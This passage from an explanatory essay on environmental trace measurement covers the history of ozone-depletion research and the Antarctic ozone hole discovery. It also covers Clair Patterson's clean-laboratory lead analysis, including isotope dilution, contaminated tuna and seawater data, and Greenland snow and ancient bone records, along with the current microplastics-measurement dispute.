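The cycle destroys one ozone molecule and uses up an oxygen atom that might have formed another. It also releases the chlorine atom, which can start again about a minute later. After about 1,000 rounds, on average, the chlorine reacts with methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, until hydroxyl frees it again. This happens about 100 times before rain removes the chlorine, so each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had discovered the same cycle earlier in 1973, while studying chlorine from volcanoes and from the planned space shuttle's exhaust.

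Molina and Rowland published their argument in *Nature* in June 1974. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground. Manufacturers were releasing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, and the paper estimated that if emissions continued at that rate, concentrations would level off at 10 to 30 times the existing level.

Lovelock's readings showed that the gas was everywhere and, together with the production figures, that it lasted a long time, but nothing in them suggested an effect on ozone. He thought an unreactive gas at a few dozen parts per trillion was harmless. Molina and Rowland reasoned that because the gas was unreactive, it would reach the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres up that contains most of the ozone. Lovelock remained cautious for years. In August 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Spray cans and the perils of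 environmental dissent* reported that he and the writer Michael Allaby did not deny the danger but considered a ban on CFC spray cans premature.

The 1974 argument was still a prediction, because nobody had measured chlorine compounds in the stratosphere. CFC manufacturers emphasized this. In 1975 two research groups collected stratospheric air using balloons that carried empty containers with pressure-sensitive valves. The concentration of CFC-11 in the samples decreased with height as Molina and Rowland had calculated.

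Slow mixing of the air alone could not have caused the drop. Rowland later compared CFC-11 with carbon tetrafluoride, a gas that ultraviolet light can't break up at those heights. In samples taken up to 35 kilometres, the concentration of carbon tetrafluoride hardly changed with altitude, while that of CFC-11 fell steeply. These results confirmed where CFCs break down but did not show that ozone had decreased.

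### Measuring the lifetime directly

The calculated lifetimes were correct only if CFCs had no other important way to leave the air. Chemists could test each suggested process, but they might overlook one. They could instead measure how much CFC remained, compare it with how much had been released, and work out the rate of loss from all causes.

Measuring chlorofluorocarbons throughout the atmosphere required air from remote places. Rowland contrasts a sample from Tokyo in 1989, which was full of industrial gases, with one from near Barrow in Alaska. The Tokyo reading was accurate but was a poor guide to global levels, because city air is a minute fraction of the atmosphere. Air mixes quickly from west to east, so a set of samples from remote sites at different latitudes is enough for a good global estimate. Rowland's group collected air in steel canisters and found that CFC-11 was only about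 10% lower in the far south than in the north.

The Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment measured CFC-11 several times a day at four fixed stations. Its thousands of readings showed a rapid rise at every latitude. The network later became the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment. In the northern hemisphere, the level of CFC-11 rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. By 1995, the best estimates of lifetime from such measurements were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. Both were within the ranges calculated two decades earlier, whereas a major sink missing from those calculations would have made the lifetimes shorter.

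The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built its own network. In 2000 and 2001, it collected flasks of air at 14 sites and ran automatic instruments at eight, as Hall, Butler and colleagues describe in *Halocarbons and other Atmospheric Trace Species*. The laboratory still used electron capture detectors, now alongside mass spectrometers. At Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland, the group stopped sampling for almost a year because flasks kept disappearing in transit. By then governments had restricted CFCs, and CFC-11 was falling by about 1.75 parts per trillion a year.

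### The ozone hole

The first clear sign of large ozone losses came from a much older instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, designed in the 1920s. It measures the ozone overhead by comparing sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs the first moderately and the second hardly at all, so when there is less ozone, relatively more light reaches the instrument at the first wavelength. The result is in Dobson units, each equal to the amount of ozone that would form a layer 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. The global average is about 300.

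The British Antarctic Survey had run one of these instruments at Halley Bay since the late 1950s. Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977, and UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* says that one of his main tasks was to check and correct the instrument's data. The October ozone averages had been 300 to 320 units in the 1960s. They began to fall in the late 1970s and dropped below 200 in 1984. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the fall in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* and suggested that chlorine was responsible.

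Nobody had expected a loss of that size. Models predicted that total global ozone would fall by about 1% a decade, with the first changes appearing about 40 kilometres up. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not reported the loss first. A popular answer was that NASA's software had thrown out the low readings as errors, and that NASA found them only after the British paper came out.

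That account is largely wrong, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) by Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the satellite data. The software flagged the low values but did not delete them. It estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 units, and flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. Gavin Schmidt, writing on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, puts the cut-off at 180 units.

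NASA's processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not see the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984, when it noticed a jump in flagged readings over Antarctica. The scientists first suspected the ageing satellite but soon ruled that out. They compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal value of around 300 units, nearly twice the satellite's figure. The ground station's figure was wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and the group withdrew the readings in 1986.

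Data from Halley Bay could have settled the matter, but the British survey had not sent them to the international archive. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units. His letter went to a centre that handled balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone passed it on to the satellite team.

New South Pole readings in October 1984 agreed with the satellite data. That December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague, and in August 1985 it presented the first map of the ozone hole there. The map showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent, which readings from a single station could not have established.

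Joseph Farman gave a less kind account in an oral history interview that a reader quotes under Schmidt's article. He says that the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. Bhartia and McPeters have their team's reputation to defend, but the conference summary supports them, since they submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared. The satellite team was delayed mainly because it trusted a faulty reference measurement.

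Chlorine was still only one of several possible causes. Other scientists proposed changes in air circulation or in natural chemistry. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the cold, isolated air over Antarctica and measured ozone together with chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the ozone-destroying cycle. Rowland describes a flight on 23 August, when the winter darkness was just ending, that found chlorine monoxide already at parts-per-billion levels but ozone barely changed. By a second flight on 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone was gone. Along the ragged edge of the cold air, ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Changes in circulation alone would not explain this close relationship.

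The chemistry differed from the cycle Molina and Rowland had described. Their cycle needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower polar stratosphere. Thin clouds form there in the extreme cold, and normally stable chlorine compounds react on the cloud surfaces. When sunlight returns in spring, it breaks up the products, and the chlorine then destroys ozone through a reaction between two molecules of chlorine monoxide. In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and they noted that almost nothing was known about chlorine reacting on particles.

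### Emissions that nobody reported

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to cut CFC production by half by the end of the century. They tightened it several times, and production for almost all uses that release CFCs into the air was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. After that, scientists began using the monitoring networks to check whether countries were complying.

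In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported a rise in emissions based on NOAA's measurements. Matt Rigby, a co-author, explains in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still declining, but more slowly since 2013. He puts the unexpected emissions at about 10,000 tonnes a year. EFCTC, a European industry body for fluorocarbon producers, gives Montzka and colleagues' estimate as 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

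One ppt of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere weighs about 25,000 tonnes, so an extra 13,000 tonnes a year adds only about half a ppt to an atmosphere that then contained more than 200 ppt. A single reading could not have revealed so small a change. The researchers needed years of measurements from many sites, with calibration steady enough that instrument drift would not look like a change in the air.

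A global average also can't show where the gas comes from. To find that out, scientists need to measure downwind of the source, where polluted air stands out from the background, as it did in Lovelock's haze. Later studies traced around 60% of the increase to eastern China, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The same region was emitting more CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which can escape during the manufacture of CFC-11. This suggested that factories there were making new CFC-11, in violation of the protocol, and that the gas was not just leaking from old products. EFCTC, an industry group with an interest in the conclusion, argued that the extra emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the recovery of ozone if they stayed at that level.

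Air measurements can't distinguish a newly made CFC molecule from an old one. According to *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, refrigerators and foams made before 2010 are still releasing CFCs legally. The Montreal Protocol also lets manufacturers produce some CFCs as raw material for other chemicals if they use all of it in the process. To find a violation, scientists have to estimate the emissions from these permitted sources and subtract them from the measured total. An error in the estimate could hide illegal production or falsely suggest it.

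## Clean laboratories and isotope dilution for measuring lead

In 1948 Clair Patterson, then a graduate student at the University of Chicago, started measuring very small amounts of lead in rocks. His supervisor, Harrison Brown, believed the lead in iron meteorites could reveal the age of the Earth. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Immeasurable*, Brown promised him the project would be "duck soup". It took about five years, largely because lead from the laboratory kept getting into the samples.

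Brown's idea depended on isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Lead has four stable isotopes, with masses of 204, 206, 207 and 208. Uranium decays into lead-206 and lead-207 at known rates, so the proportions of lead isotopes in a rock that contains uranium change as the rock ages. Iron meteorites contain hardly any uranium, so Brown reasoned that their lead had kept its original proportions since the solar system formed. Those proportions would give Patterson a starting point for the calculation. But lead from dust and chemicals has different isotope proportions, and a sample contaminated with it gives the wrong age.

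*Clair Cameron Patterson*, George Tilton's memoir of his fellow student, describes the Chicago laboratory as very dusty, with no filtered air or Teflon containers. Patterson still reduced his blanks, the lead added by contamination during analysis, to about 0.1 micrograms. Tilton considers this very impressive for the time, but it is about as much lead as chemists later used in an entire sample. If a sample contained less lead than that, most of what Patterson measured came from the laboratory.

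Patterson followed Brown to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and built a much cleaner laboratory there. In 1953 he used it to separate lead from the Canyon Diablo meteorite, then measured its isotopes on a mass spectrometer back in Chicago. The measurements put the Earth's age at 4.5 billion years, later refined to 4.55 billion, which is still the accepted value.

Geochemists learned to control contamination partly because their mistakes were easy to see. Patterson and his Caltech colleague Dorothy Settle make this point in a chapter of the National Bureau of Standards' *Accuracy in Trace Analysis* (1976). If a geochemist misjudged the blank, the results tended to conflict with nuclear physics or the known history of the Earth. A chemist measuring lead in fish or lake water had no such check, so a result a hundred times too high could look reasonable.

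### How the laboratory kept lead out

By the 1970s, contamination had become a bigger obstacle to measuring lead than the detector. The atomic absorption spectrophotometer, a common instrument that measures metals by the light their atoms absorb, could detect tens of picograms of lead. Patterson and Settle warned that someone collecting a sample could add thousands of nanograms from hands, clothes and equipment, and that exhaust fumes could add thousands more on the way to the laboratory. Half a litre of ordinary laboratory air could contain 1 nanogram of lead, so shaking a liquid in a half-empty bottle could contaminate it.

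In the laboratory they recommended, outside air passes through four filters. The first catches street dust and insects, and the second finer dust. The third, made of activated charcoal, removes gases that contain lead. The fourth stops particles down to a few hundredths of a micrometre. Fans keep the air pressure highest in the room where chemists weigh their samples and lowest near the corridor, so air leaks outwards.

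The chemists were themselves a source of lead contamination, so they changed their shoes, put on caps and laboratory coats, and washed their hands every time they entered. They wore polyethylene gloves for nearly everything. At least once a week they flooded the floors with distilled water and swept it down the drains. Much of the dirt the water carried away was hair, skin and lint.

They kept samples away from Pyrex glass and most plastics, and used Teflon, very pure quartz and ordinary polyethylene instead. They filled each new Teflon bottle with concentrated nitric acid at 70°C for three days, then with warm, very dilute acid for a day, then with a fresh batch of dilute acid for five more days. The long soaks in dilute acid were necessary because the walls of a two-litre bottle still released 20 to 40 nanograms of lead in the four or five days after the concentrated acid treatment. A fully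 cleaned bottle still added about 1 nanogram of lead to a sample.

The acids and solvents that chemists use to dissolve a sample and extract its lead also contain lead. Good commercial chloroform had about 50 nanograms of lead per millilitre. The Caltech chemists washed it with acid and distilled it three times, which reduced the lead to 0.002 nanograms per millilitre but left them with 6 of the original 23 litres. They got their purest acids from the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology). These usually had about 0.01 nanograms per millilitre, but the chemists tested every bottle because a few had more than four times as much.

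They then worked out how much lead each step of an analysis added. These are their figures for tuna muscle:

| Step | Lead added (nanograms) |
| --- | --- |
| Dissolving the muscle in acid | 0.19 |
| Passing the solution through a resin column | 0.6 |
| First extraction into chloroform | 0.32 |
| Second extraction into chloroform | 0.3 |
| Evaporating and loading into the mass spectrometer | 0.01 |

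The blanks total about 1.4 nanograms, a seventieth of Patterson's blank in Chicago. With an ordinary instrument, subtracting that total gives the wrong answer, because the procedure loses about a tenth of the lead at each of three points, including some of the contamination from earlier steps. In Patterson and Settle's example, a sample with exactly 1 nanogram of lead gives a reading of between 1.8 and 1.9 nanograms. Subtracting 1.4 leaves less than half the true amount, so the chemist has to know the losses as well as the blanks.

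### Isotope dilution

Isotope dilution largely solves the problem of losses. A chemist adds a known amount of lead with unusual isotope proportions, called a spike, and measures the isotope ratio of the mixture. Similarly, someone could estimate the number of white marbles in a jar by stirring in 100 red ones, taking out a handful and counting the colours. If the handful has three white marbles for every red one, the jar holds about 300 white marbles. The size of the handful hardly matters, as long as it is large enough to be representative.

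Suppose that the sample contains N_x atoms of lead and the chemist adds N_s atoms of spike. For two isotopes, A and B, let A_x and B_x be their fractions in the sample's lead, and A_s and B_s their fractions in the spike. The mixture then contains N_x·A_x + N_s·A_s atoms of A and N_x·B_x + N_s·B_s atoms of B. The mass spectrometer measures the ratio of the two:

R = (N_x·A_x + N_s·A_s) / (N_x·B_x + N_s·B_s)

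Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the N_x terms gives

N_x(R·B_x − A_x) = N_s(A_s − R·B_s)

and therefore

N_x = N_s(A_s − R·B_s) / (R·B_x − A_x)

As an invented example, let A be lead-208 and B be lead-206. Ordinary lead is about 52.4% lead-208 and 24.1% lead-206. The spike is 99% lead-208 and 0.5% lead-206, and the chemist adds 6 × 10^12 atoms of it, or about 2 nanograms. If the measured ratio is 4.185, then

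N_x = 6 × 10^12 × (0.99 − 4.185 × 0.005) / (4.185 × 0.241 − 0.524) = 12 × 10^12 atoms

A nanogram of lead contains about 2.9 × 10^12 atoms, so this is 4.1 nanograms. The chemist also puts some spike through the whole procedure without a sample. If this blank run gives 3 × 10^12 atoms, the sample itself contained 9 × 10^12 atoms, or 3.1 nanograms.

If half the lead sticks to the beaker after the spike has mixed in, the chemist loses half the lead-208 and half the lead-206, so the ratio is still 4.185 and the answer doesn't change. This works only if the spike mixes completely with the sample's lead before any loss. In *The Occurrence and Distribution of Ca, Sr, Ba, and Pb*, a thesis from Patterson's laboratory, Burnett (1980) describes adding a lead-208 spike to fish and seaweed before dissolving them in acid. The method would miss any lead that stayed inside an undissolved grain.

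Contamination still distorts the result because it has roughly the same mix of isotopes as the lead in the sample. In the example, dust containing another 3 × 10^12 atoms would lower the ratio to 3.79 and raise the answer from 12 × 10^12 to 15 × 10^12. The error is larger if the dust gets in after the chemist has lost some of the mixture. If half is gone, the same dust is measured against only half the spike and counts double, so the answer becomes 18 × 10^12. Burnett's calculation therefore still included the losses at each step, to correct the blanks.

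Burnett tested the method on 5 grams of tuna that Caltech had already measured and that should have contained about 2 nanograms of lead. Burnett measured 4 nanograms in the sample and 2.5 in a blank run alongside it, which leaves 1.5 for the fish. But earlier measurements of the reagents and handling had suggested a blank of only 1.5 nanograms, which would leave 2.5. Burnett estimated that results at such low levels could be wrong by as much as 50%. Repeated measurements of the isotope ratio differed by only a few parts per thousand, so the blank caused nearly all of this uncertainty.

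### Fish, lakes and seawater

In 1980 Settle and Patterson published a comparison of fresh and canned albacore tuna. Tilton gives their results alongside those of US government fisheries laboratories.

| | Fresh muscle (ppb) | Canned muscle (ppb) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisheries laboratories | 400 | 700 |
| Settle and Patterson | 0.3 | 1,400 |

According to the fisheries figures, canning less than doubled the lead in tuna, but according to the Caltech figures, it increased the lead more than 4,000-fold. Barium differed by only a factor of two between the fresh and canned samples, so canning had not simply concentrated everything in the meat. Settle and Patterson concluded in *Lead in Albacore* (1980) that the contamination of canned tuna had gone unnoticed for decades "because of analytical error".

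The fisheries laboratory also analysed a sample of fresh muscle that Caltech had prepared, and found 20 ppb of lead. This was a twentieth of its usual figure, which suggests that most of the lead had been getting into its samples before the analysis. But it was still nearly 70 times the Caltech result, so the laboratory was probably also adding lead during the analysis.

Cutting up a tuna can easily contaminate the muscle, because the skin contains several thousand ppb of lead. At Caltech, three people in plastic gloves dissected each fish while it was still partly frozen. One held the fish, another cut the skin, and the third pulled the skin away with tweezers. They kept changing blades, then shaved all six sides of the block of muscle before taking a sample. Burnett tried skipping the shaving step with mussels and measured 56 ppb of lead instead of 25, even though the work took place in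 a clean laboratory.

Lead even contaminated a reference material. The National Bureau of Standards prepared dried tuna for laboratories to test their methods on, using fish from the same catch as some that Caltech had measured at 0.3 ppb lead. After a cannery filleted the fish and a food company dried and ground the meat, it contained the equivalent of 120 ppb in fresh muscle. Patterson and Settle blamed the food-processing machinery rather than solder from cans, because the material was in polyethylene bags. Of the 11 university laboratories that received it, most reported no figure for lead, a few reported figures that were too high, and a few could say only that the level was below 500 ppb.

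Poor sampling could cause errors just as large. Another research group had surveyed about 170 lakes in California's High Sierra by collecting water in a bucket from a helicopter, and reported an average of 0.3 ppb of lead. Caltech's samples from streams in the same region averaged 0.015 ppb, a twentieth as much. The helicopter burned leaded fuel and released about 3 grams of lead while hovering to collect each sample.

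Patterson and Settle estimated that about 3,000 nanograms of this ended up in the bucket. The estimate must be rough, since the survey found only 1,710 nanograms in an average sample. The results for other metals are better evidence. The two groups' figures for potassium, calcium and strontium were compatible, although the survey could measure these only approximately.

Patterson also had to correct his own 1971 figure of about 30 ppt for lead in deep seawater. Five years later, he and Settle thought it could be more than ten times too high because the sampling bottle had passed through dirty water around the ship. They designed a sampler that kept its inlet in a bath of pure water until it reached the right depth, then filled while still sinking into clean water.

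Schaule and Patterson (1981), in *Lead concentrations in the northeast Pacific*, used a sampler protected from contamination by the ship. They found about 14 ppt of lead at the surface and 1 to 2 ppt from 2,000 metres down, as listed in the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute's *Lead depth profiles*.

### When laboratories agree on the wrong answer

Comparisons between laboratories showed that lead was harder to measure than other metals. In January 1980, 35 scientists from 13 countries met in Bermuda to compare methods for measuring metals and chlorinated compounds in seawater. In *The IOC/WMO/UNEP Pilot Project on Monitoring Background Levels of Selected Pollutants*, Andersen, Bewers and colleagues (1982) report that, once they had excluded outliers, the average results were close to accepted values for every metal except lead. Relatively few participants submitted results for lead.

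The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) ran a similar comparison in which 52 participants measured metals in biological tissue. All of them got comparable results for cadmium at about 1,000 ppb, but only a minority did for lead at about 500 ppb, more than a thousand times the level Settle and Patterson found in fresh albacore.

These exercises can reveal that laboratories disagree, but they may not reveal an error that most of them share. Suppose that four laboratories each test a kilogram of seawater containing 2 ppt of lead, or 2 nanograms. Three of them use similar bottles, commercial acids and unfiltered air, which add 27, 28 and 30 nanograms of lead to their samples. They report 29, 30 and 32 ppt, and their close agreement suggests good work. The fourth uses a clean laboratory and correctly reports 2 ppt, but anyone who discards outliers before averaging the results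 will discard that one.

A chemist can catch a shared error by changing the size of the sample. If a laboratory always adds 28 nanograms of lead, one kilogram of this water will appear to contain 30 ppt. Two kilograms will contain 32 nanograms, or 16 ppt. The true concentration can't depend on how much water the chemist uses, so the difference exposes the contamination. The test doesn't work if the contamination grows with the sample, for example because the chemist adds impure acid in proportion to the water.

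Patterson argued in 1965 that bad measurements had misled most experts on lead, who thought industry had no more than doubled natural levels. According to Tilton, Patterson believed laboratories had also contaminated the ancient samples used for comparison, which made the past look almost as polluted as the present.

In 1979 Patterson told US food regulators that their headquarters laboratory could not measure lead in tuna correctly. Asked whether other laboratories agreed with his results, he replied that scientific matters are not decided by majority vote. That reply was not evidence that he was right, but he could show how much lead each of his steps added, and the fisheries laboratory's own result had fallen sharply when Caltech prepared the fish. The regulators took his recommendations seriously, and within a few years he wrote that their laboratory met his standards.

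### Microplastics in human tissue

A similar dispute arose in 2025 and 2026 over microplastics, which are plastic particles less than 5 millimetres across. Interaksyon's *Questions are being raised about microplastics studies* (2026) notes that recent studies have reported plastic particles in human blood and lungs. In February 2025 Matthew Campen's group at the University of New Mexico reported a median of about 4,900 micrograms of plastic per gram of brain tissue from people who had died in 2024, nearly 50% more than in samples from 2016.

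That would be about 7 grams of plastic in a 1.4-kilogram brain, roughly the weight of a disposable spoon. IFLScience's *RFK Jr Says You Have A Spoonful Of Plastic In Your Brain* (2026) examines a version of the claim made by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and quotes the view that this is "a research field in its infancy".

Campen's group heated material from the tissue until any plastic broke down into smaller molecules, then identified these by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. Most of the plastic they reported was polyethylene, which breaks down into hydrocarbon chains. Fat can produce some of the same chains, and the brain is one of the fattiest organs in the body. Critics therefore suspect that some of the reported polyethylene was really fat. Cassandra Rauert, an Australian scientist, and her colleagues had tested the technique on human blood and found it unsuitable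 for measuring polyethylene because of this kind of interference.

An ordinary blank would not reveal the problem, because it contains no tissue and so no fat. Brain tissue without any plastic may be as hard to find as human serum without PFAS.

Critics also point to contamination. In late 2025, a group of scientists wrote in a formal comment that the brain study had limited contamination controls and lacked some validation steps. The analytical chemist Dušan Materić says more broadly in The Transmitter's *Measuring plastic in the brain* (2026) that researchers are publishing papers without "sufficient quality control". In *How Reliable Are Microplastics Data in Human Samples?*, Strachan (2026) relays another scientist's account of the limits of detecting and measuring plastics in complex biological samples. Rauert built a plastics-free laboratory for her work, which she discusses in Popular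 Science's *What do we actually know about the microplastics inside us?* (2026).

Patterson's clean laboratory would be poorly suited to measuring microplastics, because his chemists wore polyethylene gloves, covered benches with polyethylene sheets and wrapped clean equipment in polyethylene film. McNeil and Clough (2026), in *Scientists may be overestimating the amount of microplastics in the environment*, argue that laboratory gloves may be inflating the results for environmental samples.

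Campen replied in early 2026 that most of the criticism was conjecture without data, and that the field did not yet have an established procedure. His group had also used other methods, including electron microscopy, which showed tiny, shard-like fragments. The images support the claim that the tissue contained particles, but they can't confirm a total of 7 grams. Interference from fat would not easily explain why the 2024 samples gave higher readings than the 2016 samples, although differences in storage or handling might.

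## How lead isotopes and old samples showed where the lead came from

Measuring lead accurately does not show where it came from. When Patterson argued in 1965 that industry had contaminated nearly everyone, his critics could reply that people had always had lead in their blood. He needed samples from before heavy industry, such as old snow and ancient skeletons, and a way to link the lead in air or blood to particular ores.

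### "Normal" and "natural" levels

Robert Kehoe, a physician who directed the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, was the leading defender of the older view. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the lead industry built his laboratory, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research. Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive used in petrol. At a government conference in 1925, he promised that sales would stop if anyone could show an actual danger. The critics had very little data, and for decades afterwards the industry paid for most American research on the question.

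Kehoe (1960), in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, held that lead occurs naturally in the body and is harmless below about 0.8 parts per million (ppm) in blood. He based this limit on thousands of observations, in which he compared workers' medical records with tests of their blood and urine. He knew of no one who had developed inorganic lead poisoning with a blood level below the limit. This was good evidence about obvious poisoning, but it could not rule out milder harm.

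Kehoe's evidence that the lead was natural was weaker. Needleman (1998) explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that Kehoe first found lead in factory workers who did not handle the petrol additive. Critics objected that the factory had contaminated them too, so he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and also found lead in them. But the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe knew about the glaze but thought it contributed little.

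In his printed lectures, Kehoe (1961) defined "normal" as a statistical norm, based on people who were not ill and had no unusual exposure to lead. By this definition, even a population in which everyone was contaminated would have a normal level. He also gave the lead content of Caribbean and Pacific water as 0.02 milligrams per litre, or 20 ppb, and stated in a footnote that this was the limit of his method. That limit was roughly 1,400 times the 14 ppt that Schaule and Patterson later found in Pacific surface water.

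Patterson's 1965 paper separated typical levels, the averages in modern people, from natural levels, those that existed before people began to smelt lead. He had no uncontaminated person to test, so he estimated the natural level from chemistry. Patterson, in *Lead Pollution*, describes the reasoning. At each step of the food chain, plants and animals take up calcium more readily than heavier metals such as barium. If lead behaves like barium, then calcium should be about 2,000 times as abundant as lead in soil, 12,000 times in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 times in uncontaminated mammals. An adult contains about a kilogram of calcium, which gives

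1 kilogram / 500,000 = 2 milligrams of natural lead

The average American had about 100 times as much. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary of the paper published that October, compares how much lead a person would absorb each day in the two situations:

| Source | Natural (micrograms per day) | Typical (micrograms per day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
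| Cigarettes (a pack and a half) | none | 10 |

Patterson estimated that natural blood lead was below 0.01 ppm. The American average was 0.25 ppm, nearly a third of Kehoe's threshold, and Patterson concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". All of his natural figures were extrapolations. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called the estimate of natural lead "remarkably naive", but he recommended publishing the paper so that readers could see its faults.

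The two men disagreed about whether existing lead levels were natural and whether they were harmful. Patterson told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that the body's response to lead increases continuously with exposure, with no sudden threshold. Old samples could show how much lead had been in the environment before industry, but not whether existing levels were harmful.

### Surface water and deep water

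In 1962 Patterson and Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were dispersing about 80 times as much lead each year as was settling into ocean sediments. The calculation was provisional because few good measurements existed. *Concentrations of common lead in some atlantic and mediterranean waters* (Tatsumoto and Patterson, 1963) reported new ones. According to Tilton's summary, surface water had 3 to 10 times as much lead as deep water. Barium, which behaves similarly but had few industrial uses, was more concentrated in deep water.

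Deep water can take centuries to return to the surface, so a substance that has recently started falling from the air should be concentrated near the surface. Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had that pattern. Any contamination in Patterson's early deep-water samples would have made the difference between deep and surface water look smaller. MBARI lists later, cleaner measurements from the Atlantic of about 33 parts per trillion of lead at the surface and 5 parts per trillion at 3,000 metres.

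### Two centuries of Greenland snow

Seawater measurements could show that the lead was recent, but not when it arrived. Polar snow builds up in yearly layers that trap particles from the air as the snow falls. In *Concentration of Common Lead in Greenland Snow*, Murozumi and Patterson reported the first results from Camp Century, an American research base in the ice. Snow from 1964 contained 700 ppt of lead at a site the collectors had reached on foot. At another site it contained 2,500 ppt, but the collectors had driven there and towed the samples back through the vehicle's exhaust. Murozumi and Patterson estimated that the vehicle had released about a million times as much lead around the samples as the samples contained.

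The team returned in 1965 with better precautions. Murozumi, Chow and Patterson, in *The Possibility of Measuring Variations in the Intensity of Worldwide Lead Smelting*, describe a sloping shaft about 300 metres long that passed through some 200 years of snow. Workers in plastic suits cut blocks from the walls with acid-washed steel tools and sealed them in drums. Each sample provided about 50 litres of water. The team dug for the newest layers 80 kilometres from the camp. It took very old ice, carbon-dated to about 800 BC, from a tunnel at the edge of the ice sheet.

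Snow from 1750 contained about 20 parts per trillion (ppt) of lead, rising to about 80 ppt by 1940 and 210 ppt by 1965. The sharper rise after 1940 fitted the spread of leaded petrol, which American companies had introduced in 1923. Smelters lost only about 1% of their lead to the air, whereas cars released about 75% of the lead in their fuel.

A change in winds could also have brought more lead to Greenland, so the chemists measured sodium from sea salt and calcium from dust. Neither increased over the two centuries, and the samples contained too little salt and dust to account for the lead. In Antarctica, far from most industry, the lead level was low throughout. Patterson's group at first reported a roughly tenfold rise there, but Tilton notes that later work with better blanks reduced the estimate to twofold.

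The Greenland record had two weaknesses. First, lead in the snow varied with the season, and most samples covered about a year and a half, so some contained more winter snow than others. The points scattered too widely to show whether lead in snow closely followed world production. Second, the containers contaminated each sample with about 0.05 micrograms of lead and the analysis added another 0.1, which together come to 3 ppt in 50 litres. That hardly affects a reading of 210 ppt, but the chemists expected less than 1 ppt in natural snow. Most of the lead they measured in the oldest ice had probably come from their own drums and bottles.

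Other groups then reported much higher levels in old ice. Ng (1982) cites figures of 45 and 70 ppt for Greenland ice from before 1900, with no change over time. If these figures were right, much of the modern lead was natural. In *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, Ng and Patterson tested five pieces of ice core that were 1,500 to 5,500 years old. They chiselled off thin layers in turn and measured the lead in each. In the Greenland cores, lead fell from about a million ppt on the outside, where drilling had contaminated the ice, to 1.4 ppt at the centre.

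Some contamination had probably reached the centre as well, so 1.4 ppt was an upper limit, which ruled out a natural level of 45 ppt. The results supported the earlier finding that lead in Greenland snow had risen about 300-fold in 3,000 years. Claude Boutron, whose high Antarctic figure Ng and Patterson had also rejected, later worked with Patterson on *Relative levels of natural and anthropogenic lead in recent Antarctic snow*, which used the same outside-to-inside test on large blocks of snow.

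### Ancient skeletons

Snow records lead in the air, but Patterson's claim was about lead in people. In 1979 he and two colleagues published measurements of 1,600-year-old skeletons from Peru. Modern people had 700 to 1,200 times as much lead in their bones as the ancient Peruvians, far more than the hundredfold increase Patterson had estimated in 1965. Barium levels had not changed.

*Lead in ancient human bones and its relevance to historical developments*, by Patterson, Shirahata and Ericson, reports that soil moisture had added lead and barium to buried bones. Bones with more added barium also had more added lead. Industry has not changed the ratio of barium to calcium in living people, so chemists can use the modern ratio to estimate how much barium an ancient bone absorbed from the soil, and then correct the lead measurement.

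Tooth enamel seems to absorb less from the soil than bone does. *Natural skeletal levels of lead in Homo sapiens sapiens* reports that people who lived on the Pacific coast of North America 1,000 years ago had about 27 times as much barium relative to calcium in their thigh bones as in their enamel, and twice as much lead. Lead from the soil makes ancient people look more contaminated than they were, so failing to correct for it would understate the modern increase.

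*Bone analysis* provides an independent check using mummified bodies found at Qilakitsoq in Greenland. A laboratory that took only routine precautions measured 0.12 to 0.30 ppm of lead in their vertebrae, similar to the lowest levels in ancient bones from Peru and Sudan. *Lead in archeological human bones reflecting historical changes in lead production* covers about 12,000 years of burials in Italy and finds that lead levels in people largely rose and fell with estimated lead production.

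### Matching lead to an ore

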